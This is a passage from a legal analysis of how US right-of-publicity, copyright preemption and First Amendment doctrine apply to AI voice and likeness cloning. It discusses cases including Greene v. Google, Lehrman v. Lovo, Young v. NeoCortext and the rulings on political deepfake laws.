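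Johansson had better evidence of intent than Greene has. Like OpenAI, Ford's agency had approached the person whose voice it wanted and been refused, but the agency then hired an imitator and told her to copy Midler. *The Washington Post* reported seeing documents suggesting that OpenAI cast its actress before it approached Johansson. If it did, the approach looks less like the start of an imitation, though Altman's post still suggests that he was happy for the public to think of the film. *Midler* leaves open whether a company is liable for exploiting a resemblance that it did not set out to create, and OpenAI withdrew the voice before any court could consider the question.

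### When copyright displaces the claim

In its notice moving the Greene case to federal court, Google (2026) argued that federal copyright law displaced all four of Greene's claims because they were really about copying recordings. This was Google's first legal defence in the case, and it did not depend on resemblance.

This argument relies on copyright preemption. Congress wanted one national system of copyright, so federal law overrides a state claim that amounts to copyright under another name. Courts in the Ninth Circuit find a claim preempted only if it concerns the kind of subject matter that copyright covers, such as a film or a sound recording, and the right the plaintiff asserts is equivalent to one of a copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as the right to copy or distribute a work.

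Preemption can leave a performer without a remedy, because someone else often owns the copyright. In *Fleet v. CBS* (1996), two actors whom a film's producers had not paid sued under section 3344 to stop CBS from distributing the film with their performances in it. A California appeals court held that copyright law preempted the claim because CBS had used their likenesses only by distributing the recorded performances. In *Laws v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2006), the singer Debra Laws lost because Sony had used her actual voice only as part of a copyrighted recording. Sony had licensed a sample of the recording from her record company for a song by Jennifer Lopez and LL Cool J.

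Midler had the stronger legal position because Ford never used her actual voice and her recording was not copied. Copyright covers a particular performance but not a voice in general, so a performer may have a better claim against an imitator than against someone who licenses the original recording. The licensee has permission from the recording's owner, while the imitator has no permission from anyone with a say over the performer's identity.

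Judge Charles Breyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied this reasoning to AI in his *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (23 July 2026). Google had stressed the system's inputs, the recordings that Greene says it copied. Breyer held that the claims were fundamentally about the output, a voice that sounds like Greene, and that copying was at most how Google carried out the alleged misappropriation. In *Fleet* and *Laws*, by contrast, the whole complaint was about the reuse of a recorded performance. Google also argued that *Midler* did not apply because it involved a human mimic. Breyer replied that Greene's claims were just like Midler's, "but with AI rather than a voice actor". Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025) describes a similar distinction made by a federal court in New York in 2025, which held that copyright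 protects a fixed recording but does not cover a simulation of the voice.

The distinction between input and output is persuasive, but Breyer was deciding only which court should hear the case. Google had to justify moving the case to federal court, and Breyer had to resolve doubts in favour of sending it back. He found that the claims fell outside copyright's subject matter, so he did not reach the question about equivalent rights or Google's separate motion to dismiss. He also noted that copyright would displace Greene's unfair-competition claim to the extent that Greene treated the copying itself as the wrong.

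Greene has also sued under section 3344. The *Midler* judges read that statute as covering only a person's actual voice, whereas Tennessee's newer statute expressly covers simulations. Under the *Midler* reading, Greene would want to prove that Google built Charlie from his recordings. But the more his case depends on copied recordings, the more it resembles the copyright claim that Google says it is. The judge-made claim avoids this problem because it requires only a deliberate imitation. California's state courts may also read section 3344 more broadly, since a federal court's interpretation of state law does not bind them.

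Back in state court, Google filed a demurrer, a motion arguing that a complaint fails in law even if every fact it alleges is true. Coats (2026), in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*, reported on 29 October that the judge had overruled it. Greene can now try to prove his case, and Google can produce its actor in its defense.

### The familiar narrator

In Case D, the company's strongest fact is that the actor it recorded consented, but this does not settle the matter because an actor can license only his own voice and cannot give permission on behalf of the radio host. Midler's imitator and Barbara Reynolds also consented.

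The host must first show that his voice is distinctive and widely known. The holding in *Midler* covers professional singers, but its reasoning extends to speech, since the court's example was recognising a friend after a few words on the telephone. He must also show that his audience takes the narrator to be him, which is harder. It is not enough for listeners to recognise a warm, unhurried public-radio style. A fair test would play the narrator's voice among many similar ones to people who know the host, without first suggesting his name.

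The host must then show that the resemblance was no accident. At common law, coincidence is generally not enough, because the defendant must have used the plaintiff's identity. In 1982 a federal judge in Illinois dismissed a claim by a woodcarver named T.J. Hooker against the makers of the police drama *T.J. Hooker*, since nothing suggested that they had meant him. The host's case would be much stronger if he had a casting brief that asked for "someone like" him, an earlier offer that he turned down, or notes showing that engineers adjusted the voice until it matched his broadcasts. If the brief asked only for a friendly male narrator and the actor spoke naturally, the host should lose, even if people who know him well cannot tell the voices apart. Greene's case may depend on similar records.

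Case D is difficult when the actor's natural voice happens to resemble the host's. After the host complains, the company confirms that listeners are confused but keeps selling the voice because customers like it. A strict reading of *Midler* protects the company because it has imitated no one. The host can reply that the company now knowingly profits from his identity, much as the toilet company did with Carson's. But a court order against the voice would also stop the actor from selling the way he naturally speaks. If the company merely leaves the voice on its menu, the actor's interest should prevail. If it starts advertising the voice to the host's listeners as one they already know, it is using the host's identity to sell the voice, and the innocent casting no longer protects it.

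## Whether training, offering or running a model uses a person

Even if every listener takes the narrator in Case D for the radio host, the host must still show that the company used his identity and, in many states, that it did so for a commercial purpose. New York's statute, which now also covers voices, applies only to uses in advertising or trade. California's section 3344 requires that the defendant knowingly used the person's identity in products or in selling, while the state's judge-made claim covers uses that give the defendant any advantage.

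Right of publicity rules developed around posters, packaging and commercials, where using a face and publishing it were usually the same act. With AI, a person's likeness can be used in several steps before anything is published. A company can train a model on someone's recordings, release a model able to imitate that person, and advertise the ability. The system then generates a clip for a customer, who may or may not publish it. Courts have considered only some of these acts, and only at an early stage of litigation, when judges assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true.

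### Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman

The fullest ruling so far is Judge J. Paul Oetken's (2025) in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, a case brought by two New York voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage. By their account, a buyer on Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work, paid Sage $400 in 2019 to read what he called test scripts for radio advertisements, and told her the recordings were for internal use only. In 2020 another buyer paid Lehrman $1,200 and assured him in writing that his recordings were only for academic research. Both buyers allegedly worked for Lovo, which sold subscriptions to software that turns text into narration.

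In July 2023 the two actors heard a podcast narrator who sounded identical to Lehrman. Lovo was selling that voice as "Kyle Snow", allegedly as its default, and had cloned Sage's voice as "Sally Coleman". It promised paying subscribers full commercial rights in whatever they made. When the actors' lawyers complained, Lovo replied that it had permission and that the two voices had hardly sold. It also said it had removed them, which the actors dispute.

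The trademark claims failed. Oetken accepted that a voice can work like a trademark, even for someone who is not a celebrity, if customers use it to identify where a product comes from. But Lehrman and Sage sold their voices as the product. He compared them to Babe Ruth, whose photographs in a baseball calendar showed the calendar's contents, not who made it. He also worried that if the claims succeeded, an actor who happened to sound like Lehrman could be sued for speaking naturally, because trademark infringement requires no bad intent.

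Most of the copyright claims failed too. Sage could continue with one because Lovo had played part of her actual recording to investors. The clones, like the voices in "Heart on My Sleeve", only imitated recordings, which copyright allows. The claim over training failed because the actors never explained in their complaint what training is. Oetken let them amend it.

The claims under New York's Civil Rights Law went ahead. Lovo mainly argued that because the legislature had added protection against digital replicas of dead people in 2021, it must have meant to leave the living without it. Oetken disagreed because New York's highest court had already held in 2018 that a computer-generated image can be a "portrait" under the statute, so legislators had no need to mention living people again. He reasoned that general words in a statute cover later technology, and that "voice" is even less tied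 to a particular medium than "picture". He thought cloning might be more pernicious than earlier kinds of appropriation, because a company with a short sample can make a person say anything, forever. The invented names did not defeat the claims either. Oetken wrote that excusing a company because it had relabelled the voice would create a "massive" loophole.

The case may never reach a verdict. According to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026), Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells a company's assets, and Judge Oetken paused the lawsuit on 28 May 2026, before a June hearing on another motion to dismiss. Lovo listed assets of $245,224, which would leave little for each voice actor in a class.

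### Training on a person's recordings

Oetken discussed training only as a copyright question. The actors proposed a class that included everyone whose voice Lovo had used without permission to create or refine its software, whether or not Lovo sold a clone of that voice. But Oetken's reasoning on the Civil Rights Law claims concerns the clones that Lovo offered and promoted, and he did not say that training alone would have been enough.

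Training is arguably a use. The company chooses the recordings because the speaker's voice is useful for training the model, and it expects to make money from the result. On a literal reading of California's judge-made claim, that is an advantage to the company, and the speaker did not consent.

Training, however, only adjusts a model's internal numbers and does not present the person to anyone who could recognise them. Lovo said it had built its software from thousands of voices. If a company blends a thousand speakers into a narrator whom none of their friends would recognise, it benefits from their work without presenting any of them to the public. Their real grievance is that the company copied their recordings, which is a matter for copyright and may therefore fall outside state law.

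Training a model on one actor in order to clone him is closer to a use, because the purpose is to reproduce his identity. But if the company deletes the clone before anyone hears it, publicity law has little to remedy. The training matters more as evidence, because it helps show that a later resemblance was not accidental, which the radio host in Case D would want to prove.

Contract law gave Lehrman and Sage a more direct claim. Both had asked what the recordings were for before handing them over, and Judge Oetken let them proceed with a claim that Lovo had broken its written promises. If a company instead collects a speaker's interviews from the internet, the speaker has no such promise to enforce.

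### Releasing a model that can imitate someone

A developer can object that a model is only able to produce a likeness and doesn't contain one. The file the developer releases contains numbers, and no picture of a given person exists until somebody asks for one. The backing singer whom Ford's agency hired could presumably imitate Bette Midler long before the agency called, and Midler had no claim against her for that ability. The claim arose when the imitation appeared in a commercial. The objection is especially strong for a general-purpose model, which may be able to depict thousands of people whom its developer never thought about. If the ability alone counted as use, the developer would be using all of them all the time, including those whom no user ever requests.

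The counterargument is that a company can exploit a person by selling the ability to imitate them. Similarly, a record company sells a performance even though the record is silent until somebody plays it. One of Lovo's founders promoted voice cloning as a way to make a voice say anything, including things its owner had never said. Judge Oetken wrote that Lovo's customers had a stake in the case because the company had "resold Plaintiffs' voices" to them for their own use.

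The reply answers the argument about file formats, but it does not show that selling a model's capacity to generate likenesses uses every person the model could depict. The test should be whether customers are paying for the particular person. A Lovo subscriber who picks the voice "Kyle Snow" gets Lehrman's voice and pays Lovo for it. A designer who subscribes to an image model to draw logos pays the same whether or not it can draw Kyland Young, and hardly anyone would cancel if the developer removed that ability.

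If the developer removed every famous person, though, some customers probably would cancel. The developer may therefore profit from celebrities as a group while owing almost nothing to any one of them. Publicity law deals badly with that kind of gain because each plaintiff has to show a use of their own identity. A class action lets many people bring their claims together, but each of them must still show that use.

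New York law may be narrower still. The legal scholar Rebecca Tushnet, in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, reads the state's cases as excluding the product itself from "trade", so that only its promotion counts. She wonders how much of the actors' loss came from Lovo's promotion and how much from the product. Oetken's examples mostly concern promotion, such as tutorials, articles and the pitch to investors, although he adds that Lehrman's clone was allegedly Lovo's default product. If Tushnet is right, Lovo could have lawfully sold both clones in New York if it had not promoted them. That would be a strange result under a statute meant to protect identity, and California avoids it by covering uses "in" products as well as advertising.

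### Advertising the ability

Young's *Class Action Complaint* (2023) avoids the argument about capacity. It says the case is about a company that used well-known Californians to pitch its product, not about whether deepfake technology is legal or what users do with it. Reface told new users to "Choose Who You'd Like to Become", and a button under each watermarked teaser offered to remove the mark for $5.99 a week or $36.99 for life. The mark, which read "made with reface app", allegedly also advertised the app to anyone who received a copy.

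Judge Wesley Hsu found the theory plausible in his trial court order, *Young v. NeoCortext, Inc.* (2023). NeoCortext had compared itself to a company that merely sells copyrighted photographs of people. Hsu thought it was more like a clothing retailer that had put old photographs of surfers in its catalogue to promote a surf theme, because NeoCortext's app, Reface, allegedly used Young to attract potential subscribers.

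In the Ninth Circuit's *Young v. NeoCortext, Inc* (2024), three appeal judges held that a searchable catalogue containing Young's clips supported the inference that NeoCortext knew it was using his likeness, even if section 3344 required knowledge about each individual plaintiff. They also held that the watermarked clips could plausibly work as advertisements, and they declined to rule that the clips had transformed his likeness enough for free speech law to protect them. Their decision is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts. Bloomberg Law's *Novel AI Face-Swapping App Challenge Can Resume in Federal Court* (2024) reported that the suit would resume in the trial court. The judges had not found NeoCortext liable.

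NeoCortext could appeal immediately because it had invoked California's anti-SLAPP statute, which lets defendants ask a court to throw out weak lawsuits over speech at an early stage. The Ninth Circuit, which heard that appeal, ended the right to an immediate appeal in October 2025, as Turner, Laidman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Ninth Circuit Removes Right to Immediate Appeal From Denials of California Anti-SLAPP*. An AI company that loses an anti-SLAPP motion in the western federal courts will now usually have to settle or defend the case to judgment before it can appeal.

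The teaser theory is older than generative AI and can be expensive for defendants. Spokeo, a website that sells information about people, advertised subscriptions with partly redacted profiles of real individuals, much as Reface allegedly used celebrities. In *Kellman et al v. Spokeo, Inc* (2022), Judge William Orrick refused to dismiss a lawsuit over the profiles. The court later certified classes of Californians and Ohioans, who did not have to be famous, and Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* describes a proposed settlement of $10 million.

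Advertising is therefore the clearest of the five uses, but a company has one serious defence. Tushnet points to New York's incidental-use doctrine, which protects an advertisement that shows what is in a product if the product itself does not violate the right. For example, a publisher may put a biography's subject on a poster for the book. If selling a voice clone is lawful, Lovo could argue that playing the clone in a tutorial is lawful too. The claim over the advertisement would then depend on the harder question of whether the product uses the person.

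### Generating an output for one user

When someone makes a clip of Young with Reface, the one who "uses" him could be the app's user or its operator, NeoCortext. Hsu wrote that users, not NeoCortext, exercise free speech when they create images, but he was deciding only whether the lawsuit involved speech at all. He then let Young's claim against the company for putting him into its product proceed. The user and the operator can both use the same person in the same clip, for different purposes.

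The watermark on free clips shows the operator's purpose. Paid clips carry no logo, but Young says each is itself a paid product made from his likeness, and Hsu's reasoning extends to that claim. The appeal judges discussed only the watermarked clips and left open whether an operator uses someone simply by making an unmarked picture for a paying customer.

Oetken came close to saying that running a model uses a person when he considered whether the actors had sued in time. New York allows one year to sue from first publication, and Lovo had begun promoting the clones well over a year before the suit. A new publication restarts the year. Oetken reasoned that Lovo's software, unlike an old photograph on a website, kept producing new clips in the actors' voices, and that these might count as new publications. If that is right, an operator that runs a clone on its own servers may commit a new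 violation with every clip. A developer that publishes a model for download and never runs it again makes no new clips, so any claim against it has to rest on the release.

The user's position is usually easier. If he has an AI clone of a singer's voice read a bedtime story at home, he uses her voice in the ordinary sense, but not for advertising or trade, so New York law gives her no claim against him. California's looser rule might cover the advantage he gets, but she would struggle to prove that a clip nobody else heard injured her. The operator that charged him for the clip could still be liable because its purpose was commercial.

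### Publishing the output

Courts already recognize publication as a use. The drinks company in Case A broadcasts the singer's cloned voice to sell its drink, and a court would find a use as easily as in Midler's case. Neither the software's role in making the recording nor the commercial rights promised in the app's terms would help the company. Oetken warned that Lovo's subscribers could be liable in New York despite such a promise, and for that reason he let the actors sue Lovo for misleading its customers. Tushnet would limit the subscribers' liability to their own advertising and trade.

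The law can treat the seller of a voice more harshly than the customer who broadcasts it. New York's statute does not cover newsworthy uses or matters of public interest, so the producers of the podcast in which the actors first heard Kyle Snow may have been free to broadcast the voice even though Lovo was not free to sell it to them.

The right of publicity is harder to apply to the other two publishers because neither sells anything. In Case B, a user posts the satire of the senator. In Case C, a man sends a sexual image of his former colleague to people she knows. His publication is the most damaging in the four cases, but a statute confined to advertising and trade does not cover it.

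### From a name in the menu to an open prompt

Grammarly, a writing assistant, offered a feature called Expert Review. For $12 a month, users got AI-generated comments on their writing under the names of real people, including the novelist Stephen King, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and dozens of working journalists, according to Schneider's *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue*. None of them had agreed to it. The journalist Julia Angwin sued Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, in federal court in New York on 11 March 2026, seeking more than $5 million, and the company switched the feature off the same day. She sued under both California's and New York's publicity laws, and the feature had allegedly been running since August 2025, according to Claim Depot's *Grammarly class action claims AI feature used journalists' names without consent*. Superhuman's chief executive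 promised a redesign that would give experts more control.

Unlike Lovo, which copied voices and hid the names, Grammarly used names without any voice or face, which makes recognition easy to prove. Grammarly's best argument is about purpose. Gizmodo's *Grammarly Allegedly Misappropriated Names of Journalists, Says Class Action Suit* reports that the company described the experts as "inspiration". A writing teacher may certainly tell a class how King builds suspense, and a tool that summarised King's published advice and credited him would be doing much the same. But Expert Review attached people's names to new comments they had never made, in a feature that customers paid for. That looks like a use in a product, and probably for trade, unless Tushnet's narrow reading of New York law prevails.

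Stephen King would have a weak claim against the company behind an ordinary chatbot if a user asked it for comments in his manner, even if the reply matched Grammarly's word for word. The user supplied the name, and the company never offered King to anyone and does not sell his presence in its training data. Section 3344 also requires knowing use, and there is no catalogue from which a judge could infer that the company knew it was using him.

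The same holds for voices. If an app lists a singer in its menu, under her own name or an invented one, the company is offering her voice as part of its product. If a general-purpose audio model can imitate her only because her songs were in its training data, and nobody at the company has mentioned this ability, the company has probably not used her by releasing the model. Its position worsens if a launch video demonstrates the imitation or the search box suggests her name.

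The hardest case is a company that says nothing about her but learns from its own records that thousands of people subscribe for her voice. It then knowingly profits from her in particular. A New York court that looked only for promotion would find none. A California court could find an advantage to the company under the judge-made claim, and the company's silence would be a poor defence if its records showed that customers were paying for her voice.

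## Where publicity rights meet free speech

A plaintiff who proves that someone used her identity without consent can still lose, because the US Constitution's First Amendment, which protects speech and the press, also limits private lawsuits. Advertising gets less of this protection than other speech, and political speech gets the most. Songs, films and games are protected speech too, but they can compete with the people they imitate, and courts use at least five tests to decide when those people can object. The Supreme Court has considered the right of publicity only once, and it did not choose a test.

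### The human cannonball

Hugo Zacchini earned his living by being fired from a cannon into a net about 200 feet away, an act that lasted about 15 seconds. At an Ohio county fair in 1972, he asked a television reporter not to film it. The reporter returned the next day on his producer's orders and filmed the whole act, which the station showed on its late news with friendly commentary. Zacchini sued for $25,000 in damages. Ohio's highest court agreed that he had a right of publicity but ruled for the station because a newscast may report matters of public interest.

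Five of the nine US Supreme Court justices reversed that decision in *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting Co* (1977). They held that the First Amendment does not protect a station that broadcasts a performer's "entire act" without his consent, just as it would not let the station broadcast a copyrighted play for free. People would be less willing to pay to see the act if they could watch it on television. The public would lose nothing, since Zacchini wanted a fee and had not tried to stop the broadcast.

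Justice Lewis Powell dissented, joined by two others. He thought editors who could not tell whether a clip showed an "entire act" would drop the story. The phrase was unclear even in this case, because several minutes of fanfare had probably preceded the cannon shot. He would have looked instead at the station's use of the film, which he considered ordinary news reporting.

The ruling settles little about AI because the majority tied it closely to unusual facts. They distinguished Zacchini's claim from the usual complaint that an advertisement used someone's name or likeness, and they declined to say where protected reporting ends. They also noted that he was not trying to stop the station from staging its own human cannonball act. A new performance in a singer's cloned voice is arguably closer to a rival act than to a film of her own performance. But the majority's main concern, that a free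 copy would threaten a performer's living, applies at least as well to voice clones as to the newscast.

The majority also remarked that in publicity cases "the only question is who gets to do the publishing". That is true of an entertainer who wants to be paid, but not of the senator in Case B, who would prefer that nobody publish the clip.

### How much the maker added

California's transformative-use test protects a work that adds enough expression to be more than a likeness of the person. The state's Supreme Court devised it in *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup* (2001), borrowing from the fair-use rules in copyright. Saderup had drawn the Three Stooges in charcoal and sold the drawing on prints and T-shirts. The court asked whether the comedians' likeness was one of the "raw materials" of a new work or its "very sum and substance". In close cases, judges could also consider whether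 the work's value came mainly from the celebrity's fame. Saderup lost because his drawing, though skillful, was only an accurate portrait. The judges contrasted it with Andy Warhol's silkscreens of film stars, which they saw as a comment on celebrity.

The same court protected a comic book in *Winter v. DC Comics* (2003). Its villains, Johnny and Edgar Autumn, were half human and half worm, with the pale faces and long white hair of the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter. The judges thought the comic's drawings would not satisfy a fan who wanted a picture of the Winters.

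In 2013, two federal appeals courts applied the test to college football video games made by Electronic Arts (EA). The games did not name the players, but their figures matched real athletes' shirt numbers, builds and home states. Two former quarterbacks, Ryan Hart and Sam Keller, each defeated EA's free speech defence by two votes to one. The majorities concentrated on the figures and gave little weight to the creativity in the rest of the games. In their view, the games showed the athletes doing what had made them known, in realistic stadiums. EA pointed out that users could change a figure's appearance, but the majorities did not think this transformed the likeness EA had supplied. The trial judge in Kyland Young's case against Reface's developer reasoned similarly. In a passage that Quinn Emanuel quotes, the judge wrote that a face-swapped picture "still depicts the rest of Young's body"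 in the setting where he became famous.

### Purpose and relevance

In *Doe v. TCI Cablevision* (2003), a case about another comic-book villain, Missouri's highest court reached the opposite result from California's. The hockey player Tony Twist had sued over a mafia boss in the *Spawn* series who shared his name. Under Missouri's predominant-purpose test, a court decides whether a product mainly exploits the commercial value of someone's identity or mainly makes an expressive comment about that person. The villain was not a comment on the real Twist, and there was evidence that the comic's creator had marketed products to hockey fans. A jury eventually awarded Twist $15 million. Oddly for a free speech test, it favours a writer who attacks a celebrity over one who borrows a famous name for atmosphere.

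The relatedness test is much easier for a defendant to meet. It comes from *Rogers v. Grimaldi* (1989), in which the dancer Ginger Rogers sued over *Ginger and Fred*, Federico Fellini's film about two Italian performers who had imitated her and Fred Astaire. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, rejected her publicity claim. It held that a film title may use a celebrity's name unless the title is "wholly unrelated" to the film or is a disguised advertisement for something else. The court applied a similar rule to her trademark claim but added that the title must not explicitly mislead people about the film's source or content.

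The Supreme Court narrowed the trademark rule in *Jack Daniel's v. VIP Products* (2023), a case about a dog toy that resembled a whiskey bottle. The justices unanimously held that *Rogers* gives no special protection to a company that uses another's trademark as a brand for its own goods. They did not decide whether the rule is sound for film titles, and the case did not involve the publicity rule, so a court can still apply relatedness to a publicity claim. But an AI company that named its voice app after a singer could expect little help from *Rogers* if she also sued under trademark law.

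### Balancing and strict scrutiny

Some courts weigh the competing interests case by case. In *Cardtoons v. Major League Baseball Players Association* (1996), a company made trading cards that mocked players, including one of Barry Bonds as "Treasury Bonds". The Tenth Circuit found that the cards violated Oklahoma's publicity statute but that the First Amendment protected them. Celebrities rarely license jokes at their own expense, so a right to refuse would leave the public with few such jokes, while players would lose little income if the cards were allowed.

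The Eighth Circuit used the same method in *C.B.C. Distribution v. Major League Baseball Advanced Media* (2007), in which a fantasy baseball company used players' names and statistics without a licence. The judges ruled for the company because the information was already public and the players earned large sums without the extra fees. Balancing lets judges consider what matters in each case, but it makes the result hard for an artist to predict before publishing.

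The Ninth Circuit applied a stricter test in *Sarver v. Chartier* (2016). Jeffrey Sarver, an army bomb-disposal expert, claimed that the makers of *The Hurt Locker* had modelled its hero on him. The judges held that applying California's publicity law to the film would restrict speech because of its content. The law therefore had to pass strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show a compelling interest and to suppress no more speech than necessary to serve it. The law failed this test. The judges distinguished Sarver, who had simply done his job, from Zacchini and Keller, who had invested in a performance or a marketable identity. One awkward consequence is that a person who has sold his fame may have more control over how films and games depict him than a private person who never sought fame.

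### The singer and the senator

The tests agree about the drinks company in Case A but differ somewhat about the senator's clip in Case B.

| Test | Case A: the singer's advertisement | Case B: the satirical senator |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative use | The company loses, because it wanted a literal copy of her voice | Uncertain, because the likeness is literal but the scene is invented |
| Predominant purpose | The company loses, because it exploits her fame to sell a drink | The user wins, because the clip is a comment on the senator |
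| Relatedness | The company loses, because the use is an advertisement | The user wins, because the senator is the subject of the clip |
| Case-by-case balancing | The company loses, because it takes her fee and adds little to public debate | The user probably wins, though a judge might give weight to the viewers who are fooled |
| Strict scrutiny | The company loses, because courts apply a weaker standard to advertising | The user almost certainly wins |

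Case B is uncertain under the transformative-use test because courts disagree about what to examine. A judge who followed the football cases would focus on the senator herself, who is shown realistically in a politician's usual role, speaking from a podium. Another judge might look at the whole clip and see a joke about corruption that uses her face as raw material. The user would probably still win, partly because many publicity laws do not cover non-commercial political jokes.

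The disagreement is much greater if the cloned voice sings a new song, as in "Heart on My Sleeve". The new melody and lyrics help the songwriter under transformative use, but he made the voices as close to Drake's and The Weeknd's as he could. A Missouri court might find that the track mainly exploited their fame, since few people would have listened to it otherwise. Under relatedness the songwriter should win, because the voices are part of the song and the song is not an advertisement. In a court that uses a balancing test, the result could depend on whether listeners played the track instead of the artists' own recordings. *Sarver* might not help the songwriter, because both artists have invested heavily in the voices he copied.

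### Why realism counts against the maker

A digital replica is realistic by definition, and realism is a disadvantage under the transformative-use test. Accuracy counted against both Saderup and EA. As an AI developer makes faces and voices more lifelike, a court can find less in the result that differs from the real person. A crude cartoon of the senator would be legally safer than the convincing clip in Case B, although both make the same joke.

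It is sensible to treat lifelike copies with suspicion because they are the most likely to replace the original. Someone who wants to hear a singer might settle for a perfect clone but not for a cartoon. The Supreme Court had the same concern about Zacchini's audience.

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh objected to the *Comedy III* test in 2003. He argued that the First Amendment protects a faithful portrayal as well as a fanciful one. A news photograph or a biography is valuable because it is accurate, and few people would require its author to distort the subject to earn protection. The test also makes judges act as art critics, because they must explain why Warhol's portraits convey a message and Saderup's do not.

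Post and Rothman also reject the test. They argue that courts should first identify which of four interests a plaintiff wants to protect: a performance, the commercial value of an identity, control over its use, or dignity. Courts should then consider what kind of speech is at stake. Preventing a copy from replacing a performer's own work can justify a restriction that a general wish for control cannot.

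*De Havilland v. FX Networks* (2018) supports the critics. The actress Olivia de Havilland sued over *Feud*, a television drama about the rivalry between Bette Davis and Joan Crawford, in which Catherine Zeta-Jones played de Havilland. The trial judge thought the series was not transformative because FX had tried to portray her as realistically as possible. On that reasoning, almost any careful historical drama would need its subjects' permission. A California appeals court reversed, holding that the First Amendment protected the series and that even a living legend does not "own history". The court also said the series would pass the transformative-use test, since de Havilland's character appeared for less than 17 minutes in a drama of more than six hours.

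The decision helps a filmmaker who uses AI to portray a real person in a docudrama, but the help may be limited because Zeta-Jones gave her own performance and no viewer mistook her for de Havilland. A studio that generated de Havilland's own face and voice would replace something she used to sell.

The critics have the better argument. In Case B, realism makes the joke work and doesn't replace anything the senator sells. The songwriter who clones a singer may add a lot of original music and still take work from the singer. Courts would do better to ask whether the output competes with the person's own performances than how closely it resembles the person.

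### Who is speaking

A free speech defence depends on someone's right to speak or to receive speech, so courts need to know whose right is involved when a machine produces the clip. In Case B, the user's right to speak is clearly involved, because he chose the senator, the auction and the point of the joke. He keeps that right when he uses a video model, just as he would if he used a camera.

The app operator also speaks when it chooses which celebrities to put in a catalogue or what to say in its advertisements. The operator's message is harder to find in a clip that the app generates automatically from a user's prompt. But American courts sometimes let a business defend its customers' rights, as when booksellers challenge laws that would keep books from readers.

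Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, followed that approach in May 2025 in a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. She was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but she allowed the company to rely on its users' First Amendment rights. An image or voice app could make the same argument.

A model developer is less involved in making the clip. Its decisions about what the model should refuse may express a view, but the developer cannot plausibly claim that a joke it never imagined is its own message. Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that the First Amendment should generally protect AI output anyway, largely because people use it to speak and to learn. If they are right, even a clip nobody intended could have some protection, because people have a right to receive it.

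A company that defends itself by invoking its users' free speech rights should get only as much protection as those users need. If the senator sued the operator in Case B, the operator could fairly argue that making it pay would suppress satire. But the operator could not defend selling a singer's voice to drinks companies by pointing out that some customers are satirists, if she sued it for listing her voice in a menu.

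The transformative-use test also creates a problem for operators, because a court applying it looks for the defendant's own expression. EA got no credit for changes its users might make. If a user writes the joke and the app supplies the senator's face, the operator has contributed mainly the realistic likeness, which counts against it.

### Rulings on political deepfake laws

More than half of the states have laws against deceptive election deepfakes, according to a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen reported in The Washington Times (2026). Several federal courts have ruled on such laws. These are not publicity laws, but the rulings show how courts treat restrictions on clips like the one in Case B.

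In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts satire as "Mr Reagan", released a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it as parody. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced the video and in September signed two bills. AB 2839 restricted people who distributed deceptive election content, and AB 2655 required large platforms to deal with it. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

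On 29 August 2025, in *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge John Mendez of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down AB 2839 and permanently blocked its enforcement. The California law covered realistic fakes that were reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, but not flattering ones. Mendez regarded this as viewpoint discrimination and applied strict scrutiny. He accepted that the state had a compelling interest in fair elections, citing robocalls in a fake Joe Biden voice that told New Hampshire voters not to vote. But he found that California could have used narrower means, such as banning false claims about when and where to vote, or allowing only candidates who had suffered real harm to sue. AB 2839 let almost anyone who received a clip sue.

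Part of this reasoning supports publicity law. Mendez named privacy torts and defamation among the remedies that already existed, and he contrasted AB 2839 with laws aimed at "tangible harms" or at speakers who benefit materially. The singer in Case A can show a tangible harm and a speaker who benefits materially. The senator may not be able to show either, and her publicity claim would also restrict political speech because of its content.

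Mendez had ruled against AB 2655 earlier that August, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported. He relied on Section 230, the federal statute that shields online services from most liability for content that others supply. California appealed in September 2025. The briefs that the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute describes, filed in January and March 2026, concern AB 2655.

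The US District Court for the District of Hawaii also blocked the state's Act 191, which made it a crime to distribute realistic election fakes without a label in reckless disregard of the risk to a candidate's prospects. The Act exempted the developers of the technology used to make them. The plaintiffs in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026) were a satirical website and Dawn O'Brien, a resident who wanted to post an AI image of the governor holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels". Judge Shanlyn Park ruled for them on 30 January 2026. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, explains that she permanently blocked the law because Hawaii could have answered false speech with more speech. Park suggested measures including crowd-sourced fact-checking, a database of deceptive content and lessons in digital literacy.

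Those alternatives are better suited to a clip that circulates for months than to one released the night before an election. California's own expert had similarly argued in Kohls's case that deepfakes spread too fast for the government to counter them. Mendez was not persuaded, because the plaintiffs had evidence that tools such as X's Community Notes were already working at scale.

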